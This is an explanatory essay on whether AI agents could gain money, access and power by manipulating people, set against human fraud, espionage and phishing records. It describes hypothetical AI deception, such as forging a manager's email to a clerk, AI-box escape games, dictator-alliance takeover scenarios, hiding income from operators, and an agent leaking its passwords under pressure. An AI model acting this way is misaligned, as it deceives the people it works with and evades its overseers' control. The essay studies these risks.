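# Social engineering by AI systems: whether AI could gain influence and resources by manipulating people, and what human history says about the odds

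## What is social engineering, and why might an AI resort to it?

Social engineering means getting people to hand over money, access or help by exploiting their trust, fear or habits instead of breaking into systems. The term is common in computer security, where the standard example is a phishing email that poses as a message from a bank or a colleague to collect a password. For most of its history, only people carried out social engineering. AI systems can now write the message and carry on the conversation that follows. When they run as AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or code), they can also send the message and act on the reply. An AI system could therefore practise social engineering itself, whether or not anyone had asked it to.

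In a hypothetical case, a company gives an AI agent the job of renewing its software licences. One renewal stalls because a clerk in accounts has not approved the payment. Although nobody told it to, the agent poses as the clerk's manager, writes to her asking for approval by noon, and gets it.

Writing in the manager's name is deception, because it works by planting a false belief. The AI could have used other kinds of influence. Writing as itself, attaching the invoice and explaining which programs would stop working on Monday would have been rational persuasion. Openly offering to clear part of the clerk's backlog in return for a quick decision would have been honest trade. Playing on her fear of losing her job, so that she signed out of worry without seeing what had prompted it, would have been manipulation, which is influence that hides its aim or exploits a weakness so that the target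 does not knowingly agree to it. Threatening to pass on her padded expense claims would have been coercion, which is influence by threat. Persuasion is the broadest of these terms and covers any change in belief or behavior brought about through communication, whether honest or not.

### Where manipulation begins

Researchers who study AI persuasion mostly distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after a 2023 summit to survey the evidence, describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal "without their full awareness or understanding". Rational persuasion uses honest and rational arguments, so that people authentically endorse the beliefs they end up with. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) treats influence as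 the broadest category. Persuasion is influence that a person can in principle resist, and it divides into rational persuasion and manipulation. Deception is manipulation by false belief. Coercion falls outside persuasion because it forcibly narrows a person's options.

The boundary between persuasion and manipulation is less settled than the tree suggests. Bengio and colleagues call it contentious. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is a bright line, and give the selective use of facts as their example. If the agent tells the clerk only the true things that favour paying, it is unclear whether that is persuasion or manipulation.

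Philosophers have tried to define manipulation better, but they don't agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) sorts their accounts into three rough groups. Some treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, often by staying hidden. But a teenager nagging for a new phone hides nothing, and most people would still call the nagging manipulative. Others treat manipulation as trickery, which covers the forged email but not the nagging. A third group treats it as pressure, which covers nagging and guilt trips well but has trouble with a lie told without pressure. Defining manipulation as either trickery or pressure covers most cases but doesn't explain what the two have in common. Cohen (2025) concludes in *An Elusive Concept* that manipulation is still not well understood, and argues elsewhere in the same book that it has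 no sharp boundary.

This matters for reading the evidence, because studies that report "manipulation" do not always count the same thing. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user toward an objective hidden from that user. On a strict reading, this excludes the clerk's case, because she knows what the sender wants and is deceived only about who the sender is. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) is looser. It treats hidden intent as one mark of manipulation, alongside exploiting vulnerabilities and tailoring to the individual, and does not require an act to show every mark.

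Many definitions of lying and manipulation require intent, and whether a language model has intentions is disputed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one could say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, drop the intent requirement, or blame a designer who took too little care. Jones and Bergen offer a more practical definition. They call deception strategic when a system can produce true statements but selectively produces false ones where instructions or rewards favour them. An experimenter can check for that without settling what goes on inside the system, for example by testing whether the agent would have signed its own name if that had got the payment through.

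### The argument from instrumental goals

An AI might resort to social engineering partly because it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing those evaluators that an answer was correct, but no better at finding correct answers. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from good training. One agent learned to collect a coin that was always in the same spot, and it kept heading for that spot after researchers moved the coin.

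Nobody can list in advance all the unintended aims a system might pick up, and the argument from instrumental goals is an attempt to predict behaviour without such a list. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues as a means to other ends. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that AI systems of very different designs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the idea its usual form: some things raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file their tax returns without any urge to do so, because not filing gets in the way of nearly everything else.

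Money, access and continued operation are useful for very different goals. An agent looking for a cancer treatment and an agent counting the grains of sand on a beach (Bostrom's example of a pointless goal) could both use more computing time. Both need accounts and permissions, and both fail if someone switches them off early. People control these things. A clerk releases the payment, an administrator grants the password, and somebody decides whether the system keeps running. An agent that needs them can ask for them, trade for them, break in and take them, or manipulate the people who control them.

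The argument that an AI might resort to social engineering has several premises. The system must make and carry out plans in pursuit of an objective. It must also understand the world well enough to account for the people in its way. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2022) calls this strategic awareness, which roughly means that the system could predict about as well as a human what would happen if it gained more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. Money or access must help it achieve its objective, and deceiving or pressuring people must seem easier or more reliable than asking them. Finally, no other consideration can outweigh that advantage for the system. Carlsmith's argument extends to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, but an AI could defraud a single clerk without posing a threat on that scale.

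Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that showing power would help an agent does not show that the agent will pursue it, still less that it will do so however much it harms others. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. He grants that some misalignment is to be expected, but it could be as minor as slightly overvaluing people drinking green tea. He also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, whether it would give every living human tumours in order to cure cancer sooner. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

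This is a good objection to the catastrophic version of the argument, but it applies less to smaller offences, since many people who would never rob a bank have stretched the truth to get a form signed. A model's answer to an ethics question is also weak evidence of what an agent will do forty steps into a task, with a deadline, when the next step is to email someone.

Alexander Turner and colleagues gave a mathematical version of the argument in 2021. They proved that, in a simple model, states with more onward options are better for an agent under most ways of shuffling its rewards among the states. Shutdown leads to no other states, so most of the shuffled agents avoid it. Thorstad answers with a thought experiment that replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can enter but never leave. By the same counting, most agents would choose to enter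 Dreamland. If that seems absurd, then we can learn little about how any particular trained agent behaves by counting shuffled rewards.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of the idea. He models an agent with unknown goals by drawing its goals at random, without favouring any outcome. If one choice leaves open everything that another does and more, this agent is at least as likely to take it, and in that sense power is useful by default. But in many pairs of choices, neither leaves open everything the other does. His proof works for any number of outcomes above two. With four outcomes, choice A lets the agent rule out one and leaves an equal chance of each of the other three. Choice B lets it raise one outcome's chance to 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest.

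| Agent's goals | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The agent that is easy to please chooses A and the agent that is hard to please chooses B, so we can't tell which choice carries more power without knowing something about the agents' goals. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a real chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative where power is spread out and seeking it is risky, as in the present human world. Theory therefore makes small-scale manipulation by AI in that world, such as sending a clerk a forged email, plausible, but we can't use it to predict how common such manipulation will be.

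The argument is weakest in assuming that an AI's goals extend over time. Bostrom's case for self-preservation applies only if a system's final goal "extends some way into the future". A system that answers one question and stops has no use for money and no reason to keep running. Language models on their own are not very agentic, as Tarsney notes, but they behave like agents once developers place them inside software that plans, acts and adjusts to the results. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that such agents could not yet work on their own for as long as a loss of human control would require. They also noted that the time agents can work on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so that judgement may not hold for long. Still, an agent that can work for a long time on somebody else's task does not necessarily hold an aim across many tasks, which is what would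 give it reason to hoard money or resist shutdown.

### Misuse, shortcuts and independent aims

Discussions of AI and manipulation often run together three situations that call for different evidence.

In misuse, the motive to manipulate others comes entirely from the person using the AI, as when a fraudster has a model write phishing emails.

In a shortcut, an AI system manipulates someone to get an assigned task done. The clerk's case is an example, since the agent needs no lasting aim of its own and the aim the company gave it expires when the licence renews. The tactics need no sinister origin either. Jones and Bergen point out that training text contains a great deal of persuasive and deceptive writing, that training may directly reward models for producing it, and that an instruction to get someone to do something can be enough to elicit it. Smith and colleagues cite earlier studies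 in which models told only to be persuasive chose flattery, emotional appeals and false authority by themselves. Those studies lie somewhere between misuse and a shortcut, because the model chose the tactics after a person asked it to persuade. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested the same mixture at Google DeepMind in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. In one condition, they gave a model a covert goal and told it not to deceive, without instructing it to use manipulative tactics.

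A system with an independent aim manipulates people for ends that nobody gave it. This would be the case if the agent had tricked the clerk into paying for server space where a copy of itself could keep running after the company retired it. Only this kind of manipulation depends on the whole instrumental-goal argument, including the part about lasting aims. The email might look the same as one sent as a shortcut, so an investigator would have to find out where the money went and whether the behaviour stopped when the task ended.

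Human misuse of AI is well documented. When an AI-written scam works, it shows that AI can write messages that persuade people to hand over money. But it is poor evidence that an AI would choose to manipulate anyone, because the scammer still decided to steal, chose the victim and collected the proceeds. The risk from AI systems themselves is that they might manipulate people as a shortcut to completing a task, or to pursue aims of their own.

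### From motive to odds

Even if we knew why an AI might manipulate people, we still wouldn't know how often it would succeed. In nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India, Akbulut and colleagues separately measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour. The frequency of the tactics did not consistently predict these changes.

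The obvious way to estimate the odds of success is to look at human history, since many people have tried to get money, secrets or power by manipulating others. Forecasters would start with a base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred in a chosen set of past cases, called the reference class. They would then use that rate as a starting estimate for a new case. For the clerk, the base rate might be the share of forged payment requests that companies have paid.

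Choosing a reference class is harder than calculating a forecast from its success rate. Forging invoices, recruiting informants and winning control of a country through oratory are all ways of gaining something by influencing people, but there is no reason to expect them to succeed equally often. The historical record also suffers from a selection effect, meaning that the cases we know of are not a fair sample. Historians write about the impostor who reached the palace but seldom about the hundreds whom the guards turned away, and the best frauds may never have been discovered.

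An AI would also differ from the people in any of these classes. It can easily approach many targets, and Jones and Bergen note that it doesn't face the social and emotional penalties that discourage human liars. It might one day reach superhuman persuasion, meaning it would persuade better than the best humans, though the term is vague unless the task is specified. But a human con artist has a face, a body and a lifetime of experience as a person, which an AI lacks. These differences raise the question of whether the human record of manipulation can tell us how likely an AI is to succeed.

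## How could influence over people be turned into money, access and power?

How much an AI can gain by influencing a person depends on what that person controls. Someone with no money, passwords or position of authority can do little for it beyond running errands, even if they agree with it about everything. A plan to gain resources through people therefore starts with choosing people for what they control. The person must then agree and act, the money or access must reach the AI in a form it can use, and nobody must take it back. If each of those four steps had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, the whole plan would work about 41% of the time. The AI could try again with somebody else, but each attempt would add another person who might tell others about it.

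### Helpers in the physical world

An AI without a robot body needs people to carry things, sign for parcels and attend meetings. The easiest way to get this help is to pay for it. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, argues that an agent with access to a freelance-work site gains the physical abilities of whoever it hires, including their senses. For example, it could ask a courier whether food smells off. The worker doesn't need to know what the errand is for. Krook worries about crimes in which the worker has no criminal intent and the agent, as software, cannot legally have any.

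Websites for this kind of hiring already exist. RentAHuman, launched in February 2026, lets software post jobs and pay people to do them. In one early post, an agent tried to hire someone to meet its user at the door of a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected 303 job posts from the site that month. The median pay was $25 per worker, and the median post drew 29 applications. About a third of the posts (99) came through channels built for software. It is unclear how many of the employers were AIs, because people can use those channels too, an automated browser can pass for a person, and all 99 posts carried the site's label "human". RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* now advertises more than 787,000 worker profiles, so a shortage of willing workers is unlikely to stop an AI from hiring people.

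The chain is more likely to break on the employer's side. As Krook notes, the agent needs a user's card or login before it can hire anyone. In the best-known open experiments, a company also backs the agent. Andon Labs, which sets up businesses for AI systems to run, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease on a shop and the goal of making a profit. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna advertised jobs, interviewed people and hired them, then made mistakes with the staff schedules and placed large unnecessary orders. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the shop's two full-time workers (Fortune, 2026), so they can ring a person there if Luna tells them to do something odd. A worker on an anonymous site has no such contact but can still ask what the job is for, walk away or call the police.

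### Money

An AI could get money from customers, donors, investors and finance departments by selling them something, appealing to their generosity or defrauding them as human criminals do. It would also need somewhere to keep the money. An AI has no legal personhood, so an ordinary bank account would belong to a person or company that could close it. Investors could supply much larger sums, but they usually want to know who runs a business and whom they could sue.

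Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) describes a small test of whether an AI agent could make money honestly. The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis gave an agent called Cass email, social media accounts and a payment card for about two weeks. Cass designed a novelty mug and opened an online shop without being told how. The team then threatened to switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass told a newspaper's technology editor about the deadline, pitched the mug to the Science Museum in London and published many posts, but sold nothing. In an earlier task, it had run up more than $100 in AI usage costs trying to buy 50 paperclips, and had failed to buy them.

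Cass had a card, a shop and a sad story that was true as far as it could tell, but it got no customers. This was only one agent with one mug, so it doesn't show what a better agent with a better product would earn.

### Passwords and approvals

The people who control access are often junior. A support worker can reset a password, and the clerk in the licence case can release a payment. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) adds that an action that frees an AI, such as plugging something in, may look harmless to a non-expert. An AI seeking access would therefore have some reason to prefer people who don't understand what they are giving away.

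This chain can break even after the person has agreed. A payment may need a second signature, a password may open only one system, and an administrator who notices something strange can revoke that password. Even if nobody notices, the password is useful to the AI only until someone changes it.

People have also begun to give their passwords to AI agents, which can themselves be tricked. The team told Cass to share nothing sensitive with "George". Fry then joined their chat with Cass under that name, using a different phone number, and claimed that somebody was about to wipe Cass's memory and that only full disclosure could restore it. Cass handed over its usernames, passwords and access keys, then posted them on a public website. A manipulative AI might therefore get into a person's accounts by tricking their agent, without having to fool the person.

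### The developer's own staff

A developer's staff decide whether a system keeps running, what it can connect to and how to train its successor. For an AI with lasting aims, influence over those decisions could be worth more than any payment. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests that an AI might first build trust and then nudge someone torn between two options towards the one that suits its plan.

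The best-known attempt to test this route is a role-playing game. In the early 2000s, some people argued that a very capable AI would be safe if its makers confined it to a computer that could communicate with the outside only by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, replied that it would talk somebody into letting it out. In 2002 he offered to play the AI against people who said that nothing could persuade them to release it.

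In these AI-box experiments, one player acts as the AI and the other as a gatekeeper, who alone can release it. They chat by text for at least two hours. The AI player may lie, plead and invent evidence. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, the AI player can announce one, and it counts as real within the game. The AI player may not make real threats or offer real money, except by agreeing in advance to pay the gatekeeper a set sum if the AI player loses. The gatekeeper must release the AI voluntarily, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words of release doesn't count. The gatekeeper must keep talking but can refuse without giving a reason. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree. Yudkowsky wrote these rules down after his second game and says he had followed them in both.

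He won both games, with $10 and $20 at stake. He later played three more for far larger sums, won one, lost two and then stopped playing. The gatekeeper who released him in the third game suspected that the two who refused to had cared more about the money.

Yudkowsky wanted secrecy so that nobody could read the winning argument and decide it wouldn't have worked on them. But secrecy also prevents anyone from finding out why the gatekeepers gave in. They may have yielded to an argument that a real AI could use, or they may have had a reason outside the game, such as wanting to help make a point about AI risk. Ron Garret, a sceptical commenter, thought a secret bribe was by far the most likely explanation. Yudkowsky has said that he didn't bribe anyone. Other people's games are no more conclusive. In *AI Box Experiment Update #3*, Tuxedage reported playing two more games to find out whether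 an earlier win had been skill or luck, and losing both.

Yudkowsky called his results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right. If the reports are accurate, they are evidence that someone firmly resolved to refuse can still give in to text alone. They don't show how often a real gatekeeper would give in. A real gatekeeper would have much more than $20 to lose, but a real AI might have an actual cure to offer.

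The rules also left out things that matter in practice, some of which would help the AI. The gatekeeper in the game has the authority to release the AI, but Yudkowsky noted that if security is lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor with a mobile phone. Other missing factors would help the developer. The gatekeeper decides alone, and Yudkowsky suggested variants with a committee, whose members could tell the others if the AI approached them secretly. According to the containment guidelines, very few people need to deal directly with a confined AI, so its developer can screen and train them carefully. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, a paper from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, judged a confined AI that only answers questions to be safer than one that acts freely, though its users could still fall for social engineering or come to depend on it.

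Developers and users now routinely connect AI agents to the internet. Smaller decisions about which permissions an AI gets and when to retire it have largely replaced the decision whether to give it access to the outside world.

### Political protection and public sympathy

Politicians can block a shutdown order, fund data centres or relax regulation. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI would gain most where power is concentrated, because whoever influences the head of a strict hierarchy also influences the people below. In its example, a rogue AI persuades a dictator to help it in exchange for technological or political advantages. The AI might also use blackmail or try to sway elections through social media.

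No real case supports this scenario, and its obvious weakness is that a dictator who accepts an AI's help has their own aims and can take the technology, then break the promise. Rivals may also find out about the deal, and a successor may cancel it. Even according to the paper, some people are harder to persuade than others, so a failed approach may reveal part of the plan.

Public support would be harder to take away, but slower to build and to use. *AI Deception* (2023) lists AI companions, AI-led religions and media campaigns as possible sources of "soft power", as opposed to hard power, which works through violence, threats and economic coercion. People who were fond of an AI might campaign for it. But each of them has only one vote and perhaps a little money, so the AI would need a great many of them to agree on a demand and press someone who could grant it.

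### When would manipulation be the cheapest option?

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) considers what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, would need to take over the world. It lists six strategic abilities: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. Social manipulation would let the AI recruit human supporters, talk its way past gatekeepers and persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the book, Bostrom counts one of these abilities as a "superpower" only if the AI substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation at that task.

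In Bostrom's takeover story, an AI first becomes extremely intelligent, then prepares in secret, and finally acts openly once it no longer needs to hide. Manipulation matters mainly during the secret phase, when the AI might persuade its gatekeepers to connect it to the internet and talk people into serving as its "legs and hands". But it might instead hack its way out and buy people's services, so an AI that was good enough at these other methods could do without manipulation. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, whom the guide quotes, questioned an earlier step in the story, that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. He asked whether a supercomputer might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse.

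Honest trade is the obvious choice when the other party would agree even knowing all the facts. Someone willing to deliver a Pepsi for $25 doesn't need to be deceived, and a lie would only add a risk of exposure. The drawback for an AI is that someone else owns the proceeds. Any profit Luna makes belongs to Andon Labs, and Luna can spend it only as the company allows. An AI that wanted money for a purpose its operator would forbid would have to hide either the income or the spending, and the trade would no longer be honest.

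An AI could also bargain openly, for instance by offering useful work in return for a promise not to delete it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that people might strike such a deal with an AI too weak to overpower them. But it predicts that the deal would last only until the AI became strong enough to win without it, since bargains between people tend to hold when neither side can be sure of winning a fight. Even before then, trust would be a problem because neither the AI nor its developer could sue the other for breaking the deal.

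An AI that can hack into a system may have no reason to manipulate anyone if it wants data, computing time or the contents of a digital wallet. Hacking needs nobody's consent and avoids the risk that a person being manipulated becomes suspicious. But it cannot produce a witness's signature or a minister's support. Hacking can also help with manipulation, because stolen secrets can be used for blackmail.

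Manipulation has its clearest advantage when an AI needs approval from someone who would refuse if fully informed. Even then, the gain has to justify the risk. Suppose an agent needs a clerk to approve a renewal payment. An honest request works 70% of the time, a forged email works 90% of the time, and somebody traces one forgery in ten. Forgery raises the agent's chance of success by 20 percentage points but carries a 10% chance of exposure, so it is worthwhile only if the agent would lose less from exposure than twice what the payment is worth to it. An agent whose only goal is this renewal has little else to lose, so it would forge the email unless something in its training held it back. An agent that hopes to keep working for years would have a reason to make the honest request instead.

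So lasting aims, which make an AI more dangerous in the long run, may also make it better behaved from day to day. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* identifies the exception, which is an AI that expects its developer to replace it soon. Such an AI has less to lose and might act even when its plan was unlikely to work.

Approaching more people raises the risk of exposure. If each target had a 1% chance of reporting the approach, independently of the others, approaching 100 people would give a 63% chance of at least one report. A fraudster can tolerate that risk, because one report among many rarely leads to an arrest. The risk is more serious for an AI whose developer can switch off every copy after a single credible warning.

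### Payment, threats and argument

The AI-box rules excluded real payments and threats in order to test words alone. An AI outside the experiment would not be bound by those rules, and an informal contest among people suggests how much that could matter. In 2025 the newsletter writer for Manifold, a forecasting site where people bet with play money, opened a market on whether users could persuade the writer to settle that same market as "yes". The writer promised to try hard to settle it as "no", and would have put the chance of succeeding at about 80%.

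A couple of hundred people traded on the question, and many of them tried to influence the answer. Some threatened bad ratings, and the writer publicly refused to negotiate. Offers of the site's own currency achieved little because the writer already had plenty. One user threatened to cut off his toes. Pledges to charity eventually reached about $4,000, though the writer thought roughly half might have gone to charity anyway. The most persistent persuader, Tony, used AI to write daily messages and to search the writer's online past for personal details. He also visited in person, was pleasant company and explained that he had a bet with his son about the result. The writer settled the market as "yes".

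This was one person's decision about a trivial question, and critics replied that the writer had simply sold it cheaply. The case is better evidence that payment works than that threats do. The writer judged afterwards that pleasant and unpleasant methods had worked equally well, but had publicly refused to give in to the early blackmail, and cited the donations and Tony's story when explaining the final decision. The writer also noticed that pressure from one side provoked counter-pressure from the other, since anybody can match a bribe. An AI seeking public influence would meet the same resistance wherever somebody else cared about the outcome.

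Unlike argument, payment can work without changing the target's mind. It also works much the same whoever offers it, so an AI with $4,000 to give away would not have needed to be unusually eloquent. Threats don't require agreement either, and an AI doesn't need a body to threaten to publish a secret. But it must first have the secret, and the victim has to believe that it will keep quiet if they comply. Blackmail also means that at least one person, the victim, knows from the first message that something is wrong.

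A newly deployed AI has little to bargain with. It has no money, no reputation that would make its promises believable, and no way to come to the meetup as Tony did. It could do without these things if it could reliably convince most people of any viewpoint in a single conversation, an extreme ability that *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025) imagines. With enough money, it might not need that ability. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant suggested that ample funds and only human-level skill at social manipulation could be enough to get AI researchers to help an AI improve itself, and that the AI could raise the funds through business or hacking. On that view, the early sign of danger would be money that the AI's operator didn't know about, and the AI's conversations might look ordinary.

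## What does the record of fraud and espionage show?

Fraudsters and spies are the closest human parallel to an AI seeking resources by manipulation, because they try to get money, access and secrets from people who would refuse if they knew the whole story. Banks and police keep statistics on fraud, but spy agencies publish almost nothing comparable.

### What fraud takes in a year

Victims reported losing $20.9 billion in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Three of its categories depend heavily on winning or faking trust. Investment fraudsters sell a stake in something worthless or non-existent. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as a supplier or executive and gets an employee to pay the wrong account. Romance fraudsters pretend to love the victim, then ask for money.

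UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, covers similar crimes in its *Annual Fraud Report 2026*. It divides business email compromise into invoice scams and "CEO scams", which the table combines. The invoice figures include some householders who paid a fake builder or solicitor.

| Fraud in 2025 | US complaints | US losses | UK cases | UK losses | Returned to UK victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
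| Investment | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | 14,893 | £221.5 million | 48% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | 2,502 | £46.9 million | 45% |
| Romance | 23,159 | $929 million | 6,335 | £39.2 million | 67% |

The two countries' figures aren't directly comparable. The American figures come from people who chose to complain, while the British ones come from banks and cover cases they have confirmed. The banks count each defrauded account as one case. The returned money includes refunds that banks paid from their own funds, so a criminal may have kept the stolen money even when the victim was repaid.

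In the British data, romance scams involved 9.7 payments on average, because criminals usually start with small requests and build up trust. Invoice scams involved 1.6 payments and CEO scams 1.3. Someone impersonating a supplier relies on trust the real supplier has already earned, and needs it only until the victim makes the transfer.

Both sets of figures are too low. CyberScoop's *Cybercrime losses jumped 26% to $20.9 billion in 2025* (2026) notes that an unknown number of victims never report. Some are ashamed or afraid, which the FBI gives as a reason victims of sexual blackmail stay silent. Others don't yet know they are victims. UK Finance says investment scams typically take the longest to recognise, so many cases in its 2025 figures probably began earlier. The categories also overlap, since a fake romance often ends in a fake investment.

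Even complete reporting wouldn't show how often fraud succeeds, because none of the three categories has a count of the approaches that people ignored or refused.

### An investment fraud that lasted about twenty years

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, in which a fraudster pays existing investors with new investors' money and calls it profit. He had chaired the Nasdaq stock exchange and owned a genuine trading firm, so he started with a good reputation. He offered steady returns, sent out statements listing invented trades, and paid clients who withdrew money. Each payment gave them a reason to leave the rest of their money with him and recommend him to friends. ABA Journal's *SEC Never Did 'Thorough & Competent' Madoff Probe, Internal Report Says* reports that the scheme ran for about 20 years, and that for perhaps 13 of them the firm made none of the trades it claimed.

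The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, received six complaints about Madoff's fund between 1992 and 2008, according to JURIST's *SEC inspector general report details Madoff investigation errors* (2009). One came from Harry Markopolos, a fraud investigator who questioned the fund's returns. The SEC carried out three examinations and two investigations and missed the fraud each time. Its inspector general, quoted by the blog Corporate Law and Governance (2009), found that the staff had never investigated Madoff thoroughly or competently, but found no evidence that improper ties to him had influenced them.

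Madoff ran out of money during the financial crisis of 2008, when his clients asked for about $7 billion back. He confessed to his sons, who reported him that December, and he later died in prison. His clients had lost between $17 billion and $20 billion of the money they had put in, but they eventually recovered most of it. Insurance Journal's *Bernard Madoff’s Victims Collect $4.3B as US Government Fund Completes Payouts* (2025) puts the bankruptcy trustee's recoveries at $14.72 billion, on top of $4.3 billion from a government fund that brought the recoveries of 40,930 victims to about 94% of their proven losses.

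Madoff's scheme shows how long a deception can last when it keeps paying people, but it is poor evidence of how often such schemes succeed, because it is famous for being the largest ever discovered.

### A redirected payment

Evaldas Rimasauskas, a Lithuanian, took more than $120 million from two of the world's most technically capable companies. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Lithuanian Man Sentenced To 5 Years In Prison* describes his method, based on the indictment to which he pleaded guilty. He registered a company in Latvia with the same name as an Asian hardware manufacturer and opened bank accounts for it in Latvia and Cyprus. The two companies then received emails that appeared to come from the manufacturer's staff, instructing them to send their payments to those accounts. When the money arrived, he quickly moved it through banks in six places, including Slovakia and Hong Kong.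 He also arranged for banks to receive forged invoices, contracts and letters explaining the large transfers.

Roberts (2017) revealed in *Facebook and Google Were Victims of $100M Payment Scam* that the victims were Google and Facebook. Both regularly bought equipment from the real manufacturer, Quanta Computer, and owed it the money. The emails only changed where a routine payment went. Nobody had to persuade an accounts department to buy anything or believe anything surprising.

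The fraud ran from about 2013 to 2015. Facebook asked prosecutors in New York for help recovering its money, and Google said it had detected the fraud itself and alerted the authorities. Lithuanian police arrested Rimasauskas in March 2017, and an American judge later sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $49.7 million and pay $26.5 million in restitution. Facebook told Roberts it had recovered most of its loss soon after the incident, and Google said it had recouped its funds.

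Getting employees to pay was evidently easier than opening accounts, satisfying banks and keeping the money. Rimasauskas needed a registered company and forged paperwork even to attempt those steps, and he left a trail that led investigators to him. Neither of the companies he defrauded had told its investors. Roberts notes that many executives are reluctant to discuss such attacks, partly because of the stigma and partly because they don't want to encourage other criminals. Some frauds on companies may never become public.

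### A recruited insider

Kevin Mallory was a former CIA officer who spoke fluent Mandarin and was in debt. In February 2017 a supposed recruiter contacted him on LinkedIn and introduced him to a man who said he worked for a think tank in Shanghai. Mallory flew there in March and again in April. He soon concluded that the man was a Chinese intelligence officer, but carried on. He received about $25,000 and a phone for secret messages, scanned classified documents at a shop near his home in Virginia, and sent some of them to his contact.

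The arrangement lasted only a few months. American customs officers caught Mallory with $16,500 in undeclared cash when he returned from the second trip. He had told the CIA about his new contacts, and in May he showed the phone to FBI agents. He apparently expected its old messages to be hidden, but they were visible. The FBI arrested him in June, and in 2019 a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

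The think-tank story got Mallory to the first meeting, but he saw through it and agreed anyway. Money mattered more than deception, and the Chinese service found a man who needed money by looking for people with the right career history. It got some secrets for very little, and Mallory bore nearly all of the punishment. When an intelligence service spends and risks so little, it can keep trying even after many failures.

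### How often do approaches succeed?

The best data on success rates come from employers who send fake phishing emails to their own staff and count how many people click on the link. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation for eight months. The study used ten different emails. The least tempting drew clicks from 1–2% of recipients and the most tempting from about 30%, with a median of 10%.

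Over the whole period, more than 56% of the employees clicked at least once, whether or not they had received training. Avoiding one email only weakly predicted avoiding the next. An attacker who can keep trying therefore has much better odds than one who sends a single email, and needs only one suitable person in a large organisation to click.

Spear phishing, which means tailoring a phishing email to its recipient, can greatly increase the click rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 101 participants. Emails that an AI system researched and wrote by itself got 54% of recipients to click, the same rate as emails by human experts. Emails produced by AI with human help reached 56%, and arbitrary phishing emails reached 12%. The participants were divided among four groups, so one person's click could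 change a group's rate by about four percentage points.

A much larger experiment found lower rates, and the human-written emails clearly did better than the AI-written ones. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent emails to about 7,700 employees of a German university. For the AI-personalised emails, software searched the web for each address, and AI models turned the results into a profile and then a message. One senior researcher with phishing expertise wrote 100 emails by hand from the same kind of information, spending five minutes researching and two minutes writing each one.

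| Type of email | Click rate |
|---|---|
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

Czybik and colleagues say that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate, but part of that gap comes from who received which email. Most of the people sent generic emails were those the web search had found nothing about, and such people clicked less often. In small groups of about 100 people who did have information online, between 3.3% and 7.6% clicked on generic emails. Personalisation probably helped, but by less than the near-tripling suggests.

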